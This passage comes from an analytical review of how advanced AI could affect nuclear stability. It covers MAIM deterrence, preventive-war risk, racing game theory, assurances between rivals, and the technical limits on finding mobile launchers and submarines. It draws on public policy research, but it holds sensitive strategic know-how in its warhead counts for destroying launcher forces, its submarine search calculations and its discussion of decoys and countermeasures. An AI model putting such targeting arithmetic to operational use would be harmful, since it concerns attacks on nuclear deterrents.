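One side would also sometimes have less to lose than the other. Russia has almost no AI industry, so the United States could not deter Russian sabotage by threatening to sabotage Russian AI in return. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot hope to catch up. Mueller compares the situation to chess, where a player might happily give up a rook to take a queen. A state that is losing the race might likewise accept damage to its own AI projects in order to damage the leader's. To deter Russia, the United States would have to threaten something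 else that Russia valued, which would extend the dispute beyond AI.

MAIM is therefore more convincing as an account of why a state might attack than as a plan for keeping the peace. Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that a serious bid for monopoly would alarm other nuclear powers, but their case that this alarm would reliably lead to restraint is weaker.

### Why preventive wars are rare

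Mueller points out that the race will cause a war only if AI gives leaders a reason to attack and they decide that attacking is better than their other options. Most writing on AGI concentrates on the reason to attack. But states have always had plenty of reasons to fight each other, and wars between them are still rare, particularly since 1945. Leaders usually avoid risks they know to be large, and everyone can see how much damage a war between great powers would do.

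The early nuclear age supports this. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States acted on neither idea, even though both rivals were developing a weapon whose power the world had already seen. States have sabotaged nuclear programmes, as when Stuxnet damaged Iran's, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

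Mueller's example on the other side is Japan, whose leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 because they thought their position would only get worse. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively.

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND studied three scenarios for a preventive attack in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025). They concluded that the probability of war was low, but that a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A state that already has AGI would know that the technology works and might expect it to help in a war, while a state that is behind would have to attack a stronger rival based on a forecast of what AGI could do. This finding is a problem for MAIM, in which the state that is behind usually makes the threats.

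Leaders' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as its capabilities. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants discussed how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought the first to have it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. An exercise is much less frightening than a real crisis, and its players do not have to live with the consequences. But it shows how a belief about technology could lead a government to skip the delays and consultations that might otherwise prevent a mistake.

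Import AI, a newsletter that discussed Burdette and Demelash's study, argued that officials need to know how powerful AI may become, but that convincing them could make an attack more likely. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war. He admits that the US government has little influence over this, because AI companies attract investors by making the boldest predictions they can.

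So far, the governments seem less convinced. Mazarr finds that American officials expect to stay ahead and that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual contest, with no imminent defeat. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. The experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed for OpenAI did not agree on how AI would affect international security.

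James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the RAND collection that AGI will not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, so there is less reason to take extreme measures to stop anyone from getting it first. Even if he is right, a government could start a preventive war because it wrongly believed its rival would soon be able to disarm it. This is the best reason to think the race could be more dangerous than the technology, although the record since 1945 suggests that the danger is still small in any given year.

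### The argument against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a bad choice even for a country that cares only about itself. They begin with the usual argument for racing, which treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Higher numbers are better for the country making the choice:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

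Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 2, although they could each have had 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of a race between both countries from 2 to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including preventive war. Preventive war would remain a danger even if engineers learned to make AI obey its owners perfectly, since a rival could fear an obedient AI just as much. A race would also leave governments less time to calm crises and negotiate over nuclear forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. Its rival could steal the AI, sabotage it or catch up.

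With these changes, if the rival holds back, racing and holding back are both worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense, but racing is still never worse than holding back. A country that could not influence its rival would still have a slight reason to race.

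Their case therefore depends on each country's choice influencing its rival's. They argue that a country that races shows its rival that restraint is hopeless, while one that holds back makes restraint more likely. If racing guaranteed that the rival would race too, racing would be worth 1, and holding back would be better as long as the rival had more than a one in three chance of doing the same. The one in three figure is only an illustration, since their argument relies only on the order of the numbers, but it shows how much depends on what each country expects of the other.

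In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were releasing many leading models for anyone to download. They worried that talk of a race could start one.

They cannot say whether MAIM would be more or less dangerous than racing. It might prevent a race and give researchers more time to make AI safe, but it could also lead to nuclear escalation. A long standoff might encourage each state to build AI designed to fight the other. They prefer international safety agreements, with ways to verify compliance and penalties such as economic sanctions for states that don't comply. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a game-theory model, in which adding shared dangers such as misuse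 and loss of control can create conditions for cooperation.

### Assurances between rivals

Mazarr proposes almost the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also make their own societies and AI industries harder to damage, for example by spreading out computing facilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, similarly want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whether or not it wins the race.

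A promise not to attack would reassure the leader, but the rival would still fear that the leader would use its AI to destroy the rival's nuclear deterrent or overthrow its government. Delaney thinks the United States could promise not to do either but would struggle to make the promise believable, because a state with overwhelming power could break its word at little risk. He suggests building the promise into the AI. Its basic rules could forbid it from helping to overthrow a foreign government and require it to block any attempt to build an AI without the same rule.

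In principle, a similar rule could stop an AI from helping to find or disable another country's nuclear weapons. China would need a way to check that the rule was there and that the US military had no other AI without it. The United States would also have to give up a use of AI that fits its long-standing policy of damage limitation. One reason it might consider this, according to Brundage, is that the United States and China would each generally prefer the other to have secure control of its nuclear weapons, even if they would want to interfere in rare situations.

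Checking any promise about AI is hard because the same system can do civilian and military work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, argue that inspections would have to be so close that they might reveal commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, perhaps by requiring it to carry a digital watermark or run on separate hardware. This might help with software installed in a weapon, but it would help less with a general model in a commercial data centre that was used part of the time to design submarine sensors.

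Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was building a dangerous new model. They call the idea speculative, and both sides would have to trust the AI.

A leader could also reassure its rivals by leaving its data centres open to attack. Mueller notes that this would work only if rivals believed they could do enough damage to stop the leader from misbehaving, and that it conflicts with protecting the data centres. Mazarr's plan has a similar conflict, because hiding and dispersing computing facilities would make them harder to attack but also harder for a worried rival to monitor. Mueller sees fewer drawbacks in getting better at tracing secret attacks, which would discourage sabotage without threatening anyone.

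These promises about how a state will use its AI wouldn't help if the state lost control of it. In the earlier example, a completely believable promise would remove the 20 percent chance of domination but leave the 10 percent chance of losing control. To reduce that second risk, a state would have to show its rivals that its AI was safe, for instance by adopting shared testing standards or agreeing not to build certain systems yet.

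US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS wants AGI on the agenda. But Chinese officials can also read its recommendations that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

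## The case for studying specific military uses instead of AGI

While some researchers debated whether an AGI project could start a war, others continued to study one military use of AI at a time, much as RAND and SIPRI had in 2018 and 2019. Horowitz's 2026 article covers only "use cases", meaning algorithms for a specific task, and leaves out AGI. He knew of the AGI debate, having helped edit the collection on the AGI race by Kreps and colleagues in 2025.

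He prefers specific uses partly because the meaning of "AI" keeps changing. People once thought a computer that could win at chess would be intelligent. When one won, they called it programming, and the same thing happened with Go. Terms like "AGI" nearly always refer to something computers cannot do yet. A claim about software that detects missile launches is easier to test because it will still mean the same thing in ten years.

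A system also doesn't have to be very capable to be dangerous. Andrew Lohn, who wrote RAND's 2018 paper with Geist, said in a World Economic Forum article (2018) that "things that are relatively simple can raise tensions". According to SIPRI (2025), Ukraine has since used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces. In 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to put more emphasis on attacks from air and space, and explicitly included drones. The strikes show that fairly simple AI, well short of AGI, can help to reach nuclear forces, but they don't show that it makes nuclear war likely, since Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

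### What Horowitz kept from 2019

The 2019 paper by Horowitz and colleagues is mostly about software that follows if-then rules, while the 2026 article is mostly about machine learning. Horowitz's main conclusions changed much less than the technology. In both, he expects states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take the biggest risks with automation, and he worries that faster conventional war could lead states to launch on warning or let field commanders decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He still thinks an attacker with good AI would struggle to destroy submarines, for reasons such as limited battery power and the difficulty of communicating underwater.

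His main addition is a theory of how trust in a technology changes. In 2019 he and his co-authors described two opposite mistakes, refusing to rely on a machine that works and relying too much on one that doesn't. In 2026 he argues that these mistakes tend to happen in a particular order. He also explains at length why AI might not raise nuclear risk. Armed forces want their weapons to work, test them strictly and like to keep control of them. Faster detection of a launch could also give a leader more time to think. He finds it "hard to make a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one", because armed forces have barely begun to use AI with nuclear weapons.

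Some of Horowitz's evidence looks firmer in 2026 than it did in 2019. In one survey, soldiers who call in air strikes preferred aircraft with pilots on board to drones. The 2019 paper called this evidence contested, because other military personnel said that troops were learning to trust drones, but the 2026 article repeats the finding without mentioning the dispute. Horowitz has also changed his explanation of the 2009 Air France crash. In 2019 he and his co-authors blamed it on pilots who misunderstood how the automation would behave, but in 2026 he uses it as an example of pilots who trusted the autopilot too much. The difference matters because a clearer display might help pilots who misunderstand the automation, but not those who trust it too much to check it.

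Paul Scharre, one of the 2019 co-authors, also kept studying specific uses. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), he and Michael Depp argued that AI in nuclear command could lower the risk of war if it improved early warning and made second-strike forces more resilient. The arrival of frontier models does not seem to have overturned Horowitz's earlier views, although an article that excludes AGI cannot show what he thinks AGI would do.

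### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Suppose a program interprets missile-warning data correctly 95 percent of the time. Officers who think it is right 99.9 percent of the time are overconfident. Officers who think it is right only 70 percent of the time have what Horowitz calls a trust gap. If they think it is right about 95 percent of the time, they are calibrated. He expects many new technologies to pass through three periods:

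1. During the period of overconfidence, people expect more than the technology can deliver. Drivers have followed a map application off a bridge. A military might trust an immature algorithm with early warning, or take chances in a crisis because it overrates its AI surveillance.
2. During the trust gap, the technology improves but people still doubt it, perhaps because of early accidents. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better designs were already mature, and this probably hurt their army. Officers who distrust a good warning system might ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm.
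3. During calibration, experience brings expectations into line with what the technology can do.

Horowitz doesn't think every technology follows this path. DVD players, for example, improved steadily, and expectations rose with them. An accident can also turn a military against a technology and reverse its adoption. He even thinks a small trust gap could be useful in missile warning, since a little too much doubt helps protect against automation bias.

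He considers the first period the most dangerous. RAND's workshop participants also thought the risk was greatest soon after a new capability arrived, but they worried about the beliefs of the rival as well as those of the state using it. Calibration would make a state less likely to misuse its own AI, but would not correct a rival's exaggerated fear of that AI.

One of Horowitz's examples also fits the sequence badly. He uses the 2003 friendly-fire shootings by Patriot crews to illustrate the first period, although the Patriot system was far from new by then. Horowitz could answer that the users' experience matters, not the system's age. He and Lauren Kahn found that people who know little about AI are more likely to be overconfident in it. But the Patriot crews were trained operators, and their mistake suggests that experience helps only if it includes failures. The Army now trains crews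 on scenarios like those of 2003.

Frontier models are a further problem because calibration takes time and companies replace them often. A rifle worked much the same way at the end of the Civil War as at the beginning. A new version of a language model may fix the errors users have learned to expect and introduce new ones. Suppose officers need two years to learn where a model fails, but a new version arrives every six months. They would get only a quarter of the experience they need with each version. If half of what they knew carried over each time, their experience would level off at about half of what they need.

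A military could avoid this by testing one version and keeping it for years. That seems realistic for early warning, where commanders are cautious and don't need the latest model. A government that feared a rival's newer AI would find it harder, so calibration may be most difficult where competition is strongest. Horowitz's main remedy is to teach users about the strengths and limits of algorithms in general. This is sensible partly because that knowledge should last longer than familiarity with any one version.

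### Which states would take the risk

Horowitz expects states confident in their second-strike capability to be more cautious with AI, which would explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the most sensitive parts of the nuclear system. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to use it there. Horowitz presents this as a prediction that evidence from the coming years can test.

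Russia is Horowitz's main example of a state already interested in risky automation, but it is not a very clear test of whether doubt about retaliation causes that interest. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, and Horowitz attributes its interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers mostly to its weak conventional forces, which may make it depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

Russia and North Korea are also autocracies, and Horowitz thinks autocrats have their own reasons to automate. They often distrust their soldiers, who might refuse an order to launch or turn their weapons on the government. The 2019 paper briefly mentioned that a regime that feared a coup might want automation so that a few trusted people could control its nuclear forces. In 2026 Horowitz treats the type of government as one of the main influences on how states will use AI. India would help separate the two explanations,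 because it is a democracy with a fairly small arsenal.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes the opposite prediction, that authoritarian leaders will be especially unwilling to let anything else make important decisions for them. Both predictions could be right, because a dictator might insist on making the launch decision personally but automate every later step, which would remove the officers who could refuse to carry it out.

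To reduce these risks, Horowitz suggests that rivals agree to keep people in control of launch and share information about autonomous military systems. His model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged information about naval movements. He thinks that agreement slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. He admits that the states least sure of their second-strike capability may be the least willing to give up automatic launch, so those most likely to use AI dangerously might never sign.

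### The argument of "The Cost of the AGI Delusion"

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, argue that American policy should also focus on specific uses of AI. They reject the view that the first country to build AGI will gain an unassailable military advantage and lock out its competitors. Researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so nobody can say where the race would end. Horowitz and Kahn expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The first battery dates from 1799 and alternating current from the late 1880s, but most homes had no power outlets until many years later. A German invented the modern combustion engine, but the American company Ford was first to dominate the car market because it was better at production.

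Horowitz and Kahn want the United States to treat its competition with China as "a marathon, not a sprint". They say the government should train its employees to use AI, modernise its computers and data, and help useful applications spread. China already aims for widespread use in particular industries by 2027. Industry surveys cited by Horowitz and Kahn found that 88 percent of AI pilot projects never reach production. War on the Rocks reports little public evidence that the Chinese government sees an AGI breakthrough as a serious threat in the medium term. Horowitz and Kahn do not want officials to stop thinking about AGI, and they note that spending on research and electricity would also help more advanced systems arrive.

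In September 2025 they doubted that superintelligence was close, partly because the best language models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022 models, such as shallow reasoning. Models have since improved in mathematics and on long software tasks, which has weakened that part of their case.

Their argument about adoption has held up better, because it doesn't depend on the models being weak. But it applies more to economic growth than to the nuclear balance. In 1945 the United States did not have to spread nuclear technology through its economy to change the balance of power, because a few bombs were enough. Similarly, a state might threaten its rival's deterrent with one successful programme for tracking submarines. It would still have to build and deploy the sensors, but it would not need to adopt AI throughout its economy.

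### Where frontier models fit in

Three studies from 2025 take frontier models into account but treat them as one kind of military tool among several. In the SIPRI paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer focus on AI outside nuclear weapon systems, where they see a danger because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An AI-assisted cyberattack meant to disrupt a conventional war could therefore look like the start of an attack on a nuclear deterrent.

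The paper discusses language models mainly as decision aids, which may describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend what to do. An officer may overestimate these models because people can talk to them in ordinary language and they can do so many things. The authors also worry about autonomous weapons and sensors that could help destroy nuclear forces. They expect large and varied arsenals to stay fairly safe in the near term, but small ones like those of India, Pakistan and North Korea to be more vulnerable.

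CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) lists generative AI, the category that includes language models, alongside classification, prediction and autonomy. According to the report, the risk of any particular use depends on three things: the role of humans, whether the AI is a single point of failure, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. These criteria work well for frontier models. For example, if several intelligence agencies used the same language model to summarise reports for a president, a person would still make every decision. But one error in the model could make all the agencies wrong at once, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

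Herbert Lin, who reviewed Geist's book, covers a wider range of uses in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). They range from AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons, an idea he considers absurd, to auto-complete in a word processor, which staff in nuclear command almost certainly use already. Most serious proposals are in between, such as predicting when a missile part will fail, planning a cruise missile's route or suggesting options to a commander. He thinks a use is less risky when the stakes are low, people have time to review the output and know how to judge it, and they can isolate the system if it fails.

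Lin calls giving the launch codes to ChatGPT a caricature, and writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. This slightly overstates the case, since Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system. But he is right that most of the difficult choices are less dramatic than whether to let a computer launch nuclear weapons.

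One of Lin's examples shows why a more capable model would not always be safer. In November 1979, a training tape somehow got into an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. The tape imitated the sensor data of a real attack, so Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real. Somebody had to look beyond that data to see the mistake, and an AGI that received only the same false data would lack the information to do so, however intelligent it was.

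Lin is less convincing on what machine learning can discover. He argues that it reorganises what people already know and cannot create new facts from nothing. But much research consists of finding unexpected consequences of existing knowledge, and a new mathematical proof can be one of them. He is more convincing when he adds that AI must obey the laws of physics, which limit what any sensor can detect through seawater.

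He doubts that states will agree to limit AI in nuclear systems, because even very intrusive inspections could not easily verify such limits. Horowitz's proposals would require less of states, since two states can share accident reports without revealing all their software, but the proposals would also do less to stop a state from automating secretly.

Studying specific uses can also lead researchers to recommend more AI. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how wars escalate, but opposes reducing the human role in launch decisions. A researcher who asked only whether "AI" belonged in nuclear strategy could not separate those two uses.

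### What a list of uses can miss

The most serious objection to this approach is that a general system could change the nuclear balance through research, before any armed force adopted it. When Horowitz explains why AI will not easily expose submarines, he points out that an attacker would also need better batteries and smaller electronics. This is a good reason to doubt that a better image classifier would expose submarines, but it applies less to an AI that can do the work of battery researchers.

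Suppose that, besides better algorithms, tracking submarines requires longer-lasting batteries, better underwater communication and quieter drones. If each has an independent one-in-five chance of arriving within twenty years, the chance of getting all three is under 1 percent. If AI sped up research enough to raise each chance to three in five, that would rise to about 22 percent. Someone who studied only the tracking algorithm would miss most of that change.

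Horowitz accepts that the danger to second-strike forces would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume, though the survey he cites to show that experts disagree dates from 2017. His framework does not cover the possibility that AI itself would speed up the other technologies, and much of the case that AGI could end deterrence depends on that possibility.

Supporters of the use-case approach can reply that research alone does not threaten submarines. A navy would still have to choose a particular sensor, build it, test it and train people to use it. *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS paper, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI exists or will soon, but still concludes that a state would have to apply it to specific tasks at a reasonable cost, and that this might sometimes be unworkable. CNAS could therefore take AGI seriously in 2026 and keep asking the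 questions it had asked in 2025.

They can also reply that AGI is too vague to study. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that its definitions are "all over the map", from human-level intelligence to a new form of life. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a clear threshold that anyone could act on, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). This is a fair criticism of claims that everything will change on the day AGI arrives. But researchers can ask, as Pruet and colleagues did, what would happen if undersea science moved ten times faster, without deciding whether the system responsible counts as AGI.

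The approach would be stronger if it treated military research as a use of AI like any other. Pimpale already comes close to this when he estimates how far AI could lower the price of an interceptor. His numbers are uncertain, but they concern a specific weapon and critics can check them.

Even this wider version would not cover a preventive attack on a data centre, which could happen before any military had a system to adopt.

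## Can advanced AI find and destroy a hidden nuclear arsenal?

Whether AGI would end nuclear deterrence depends partly on engineering questions, such as how far sound travels in the sea and how long a missile takes to arrive. The early studies concluded that better sensing threatened hidden nuclear forces, especially mobile launchers. Pimpale thinks AI could also expose submarines and stop the missiles that survive a first strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect most of the obstacles to finding and destroying an arsenal to remain.

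An attacker faces four kinds of obstacle:

- Limits of analysis, when the attacker has the data but cannot interpret it well or quickly enough.
- Physical limits, such as flight times and the way seawater absorbs light.
- Industrial limits, such as the number of satellites a state can build and replace.
- Obstacles created by the opponent, such as decoys, jamming and false data.

AI could plausibly remove many limits on analysis. It might also ease industrial limits by making equipment cheaper, and it might help scientists invent better sensors. But it cannot make missiles arrive instantly or make seawater transparent.

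Silos are the simplest case because they are not hidden. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, weapon accuracy has "largely negated" the protection that hardening provides, while better sensing is still making concealment less effective.

Pimpale thinks future missiles could land within metres of their targets. An attacker could then use small warheads that produce little fallout and kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which might make leaders more willing to attack. But small warheads would work only if the attacker knew the target's position almost exactly, and a launcher that could be anywhere in several square kilometres would still require large ones.

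### Mobile launchers

In 2018, Geist and Lohn reported results from a RAND model of an attack on mobile launchers. The model included the limits of sensors and image processing, the speed of different weapons and the area each could destroy. If its missiles took ten minutes to arrive, an attacker that knew exactly where a launcher was would still need three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads to be confident of destroying it. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from nearby. With a flight time of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might work.

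The attacker needs so many warheads because the launcher can move while they are on their way. Suppose it drives at 30 kilometres per hour and could go in any direction:

| Time since the last sighting | Distance it could travel | Area in which it could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.5 km | 0.8 square km |
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 79 square km |
| 30 minutes | 15 km | 707 square km |

The area a launcher could reach before a weapon arrives grows with the square of the weapon's travel time, so a weapon that arrives in one minute instead of ten has a hundredth of the area to cover. These areas are upper limits, because a launcher that must keep to roads has fewer places to go.

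The area an attacker must cover grows from the moment the launcher is last seen, which may be well before the attacker fires. If a satellite last saw the launcher 20 minutes before a ten-minute missile flight began, the attacker would have to cover 707 square kilometres, compared with 79 if the last sighting came at the moment of firing. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a sample research proposal, argues that earlier writers had played down such gaps in coverage, which could repeatedly let launchers move tens of kilometres unseen. More satellites would shorten the gaps, but a state would have to build and launch them.

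An attacker could also shorten the delay by correcting a missile's aim in flight. AI might help with this, but the attacker would need new missiles as well as new software. Geist and Lohn thought the attacker could use far fewer weapons only if each had extremely sophisticated guidance in the last part of its flight.

If a rival had 100 launchers in the field, an attacker would need 300 W88 or 500 W76 warheads to destroy them, by RAND's figures, even if it knew exactly where they were. American submarines carried 981 deployed warheads in 2022, so the attack could use up between a third and a half of them. To use fewer, the attacker would have to move weapons close to the rival's territory. Geist and Lohn warned that this would alarm the rival, which might feel it had to use its missiles or lose them. The opportunity to attack would also last only minutes, which would pressure the attacker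 to act.

They suggested that rivals could agree not to base such weapons within a certain distance of each other's launchers. This is still a good idea as AI becomes more capable, because inspectors can count missiles and ships but would find it very hard to tell how well a rival's software recognises launchers.

AI could help most with finding launchers. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI is already good at recognising patterns in large amounts of data, so it could sort through this material and greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search or bombard.

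Pimpale proposes adding a large constellation of radar satellites. Radar works at night and through cloud, so launchers could no longer rely on darkness or cloud to hide their movements, as they traditionally have. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of such a constellation in 2028.

Launcher crews have other ways to hide, many of them cheap. In the same interview, Lalwani described a paper by Thomas MacDonald, formerly of the Carnegie Endowment and now at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. MacDonald's suggestions include covering roads with netting and building decoys that look and behave like launchers. In a crisis, a state could also attack satellites to open gaps in their coverage, though this would be provocative.

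AI could help an attacker tell decoys from real launchers. Suppose a state adds 300 decoys to its 100 launchers. An attacker that could not tell them apart would have to aim at all 400, which would take 1,200 W88 warheads. If AI correctly ruled out 90% of the decoys and never mistook a launcher for a decoy, the attacker would have 130 targets and need 390 warheads. But the attacker could test the AI only against decoys it knew about, and any launcher the AI mistook for a decoy would survive.

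The opponent could also mislead the AI during peacetime. American planners in the Cold War studied patterns in how the Soviet Union moved its missiles, and a modern AI might learn such patterns much better. A state that expected this could move its launchers one way for years and another way in a war. Geist and Lohn point out that an enemy can put misleading examples into an AI's training data through its own behavior, without access to the system.

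*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) examined whether a constellation of radar satellites that the United States was then considering could follow China's DF-31 missiles. Li doubted it could track them continuously if China took fairly simple countermeasures. But Li also thought the missiles might not survive, because the United States had enough warheads to attack them without tracking each one. Satellites have improved a lot since 2007, which makes tracking more plausible, but China also has many more reasons and resources to hide its launchers.

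The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) noted that no published work had fully assessed whether different sensors could together track a whole force of launchers at all times and in all conditions. The applicants had a reason to emphasise this gap because they wanted funding to fill it, but it helps explain why experts who agree about individual sensors still disagree about whether a hidden arsenal could be found and destroyed.

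The United States has to hide launchers too. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, writes that the survival of new American Army and Marine Corps launchers is uncertain, and that interfering with Chinese surveillance may be crucial. These launchers are meant to keep enemy ships away, not to deter a nuclear attack, but their crews have much the same problem staying hidden as Russian or Chinese missile crews.

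Mobile launchers are easy targets in their garrisons, with or without AI, so they protect a deterrent only once they have dispersed. Dispersing them in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. If AI made a state less sure that it could hide its dispersed launchers, the state might send them out earlier or keep more of them out all the time.

The early conclusion holds up well for launchers. AI is already suited to finding them, and their remaining protection comes mainly from flight time and the opponent's efforts to hide them. But RAND's model shows that an attacker could know where every launcher was and still be unable to destroy them all.

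### Why submarines are hard to hear

Navies search for submarines mainly with sonar, because low-frequency sound can travel a long way through seawater, while radar waves and most light travel only a short way. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It usually gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the listener has to manoeuvre or compare several sensors to locate the submarine. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. It can find a very quiet submarine, but others can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sender can detect anything.

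Submarines have become harder to hear because they are quieter and the oceans are noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming water is also reducing the range at which sonar can detect submarines in most of the areas it studied.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), the most detailed analysis of the subject, identifies false alarms as the basic problem in hunting submarines. A search may involve thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound comes from a submarine. If software made a million an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once in 100,000, it would produce ten false alarms an hour, or 240 a day, in an area with perhaps five real submarines. Making the software less sensitive would reduce false alarms but also cause it to miss more submarines.

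AI could improve this trade-off by getting better at telling a submarine from a fishing boat or a whale. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, found that none of the other technologies in the debate, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, offered a real improvement. Sanchez considers the improvement from AI incremental and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

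Tracking software links separate detections into a path, but false alarms can also form convincing paths. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that if there are too many false alarms, such software can lose its target even with unlimited computing power. A smarter program could make better use of the sound that reaches a sensor, but it could not recover information lost in noise on the way.

### How long a search would take

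Stefanick calculates how long it would take American attack submarines to find five Russian or five Chinese missile submarines in about 3 million square kilometres of sea. He assumes there are ten attack submarines, each moving at 10 kilometres per hour and able to detect a target up to 10 kilometres away on either side. He also assumes they know which part of the sea each missile submarine is in, never have a false alarm and face no opposition.

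Each hunter searches a strip 20 kilometres wide, so it covers 200 square kilometres an hour. Together, the ten would need about 63 days to cover the whole area. If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would then have found all five. But a moving submarine can enter water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of finding it after t days is then roughly

P = 1 − e^(−t/63),

which is 63 percent after 63 days and about 95 percent after 180. Even after 180 days, the chance of having found all five would be only about 77 percent, and the hunters might have lost some of those they found earlier.

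Under this formula, if AI doubled the detection range to 20 kilometres, the hunters would need about 90 days to reach a 95 percent chance of finding each submarine. To reach the same chance in a week, they would have to detect a submarine from about 260 kilometres away. That improvement would have to come mostly from new sensors, or many more of them, because the existing sonar arrays pick up only a limited amount of sound.

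American missile submarines are even harder to find because they can use tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. With the same ten hunters and detection range, an enemy would need about 625 days to cover 30 million square kilometres once, and about five years to have a 95 percent chance of finding any given submarine.

A real opponent would also be looking for the hunters. Stefanick points out that each side's chance of finding the other first depends on how quickly both can search. If China's seabed sensors, aircraft and drones found American hunters at three times the rate that the hunters found Chinese missile submarines, China would find the hunter first three times out of four. A missile submarine that is being followed can also lead the hunter past hidden sensors near its home coast.

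### Radar, lasers and underwater drones

Pimpale suggests avoiding much of this search by looking for submarines from space. A moving submarine leaves a wake that can reach the surface, where radar satellites can sometimes detect it. Stefanick accepts that satellites can detect wakes, but mostly when a submarine is moving fast near the surface. He cites Chinese simulations in which the chance of detection falls dramatically if the submarine is slow or deep or the wind is strong. Missile submarines can therefore hide by moving slowly and staying deep.

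Pimpale would also use lidar, which measures the reflections of laser pulses. He thinks that in clear weather some kinds could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Stefanick is much more doubtful. Clouds scatter the light, and they cover between 50 and nearly 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. The returning light also weakens quickly with depth.

He estimates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometres a second would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts to hit a submarine with enough pulses. Laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts, so this is a lot for a satellite, but not impossible. The larger problem is that any object about 10 metres across could look like a submarine, and a weak light shining up from a decoy could hide a real one. AI might sort out some of the false contacts, but it could not help when clouds block the view.

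To destroy a submarine, an attacker has to know where it is when the weapon arrives, so finding it once is not enough. Pimpale thinks only underwater drones could follow submarines continuously. He believes the main obstacle is that drones have difficulty operating without human control, a problem AI could solve.

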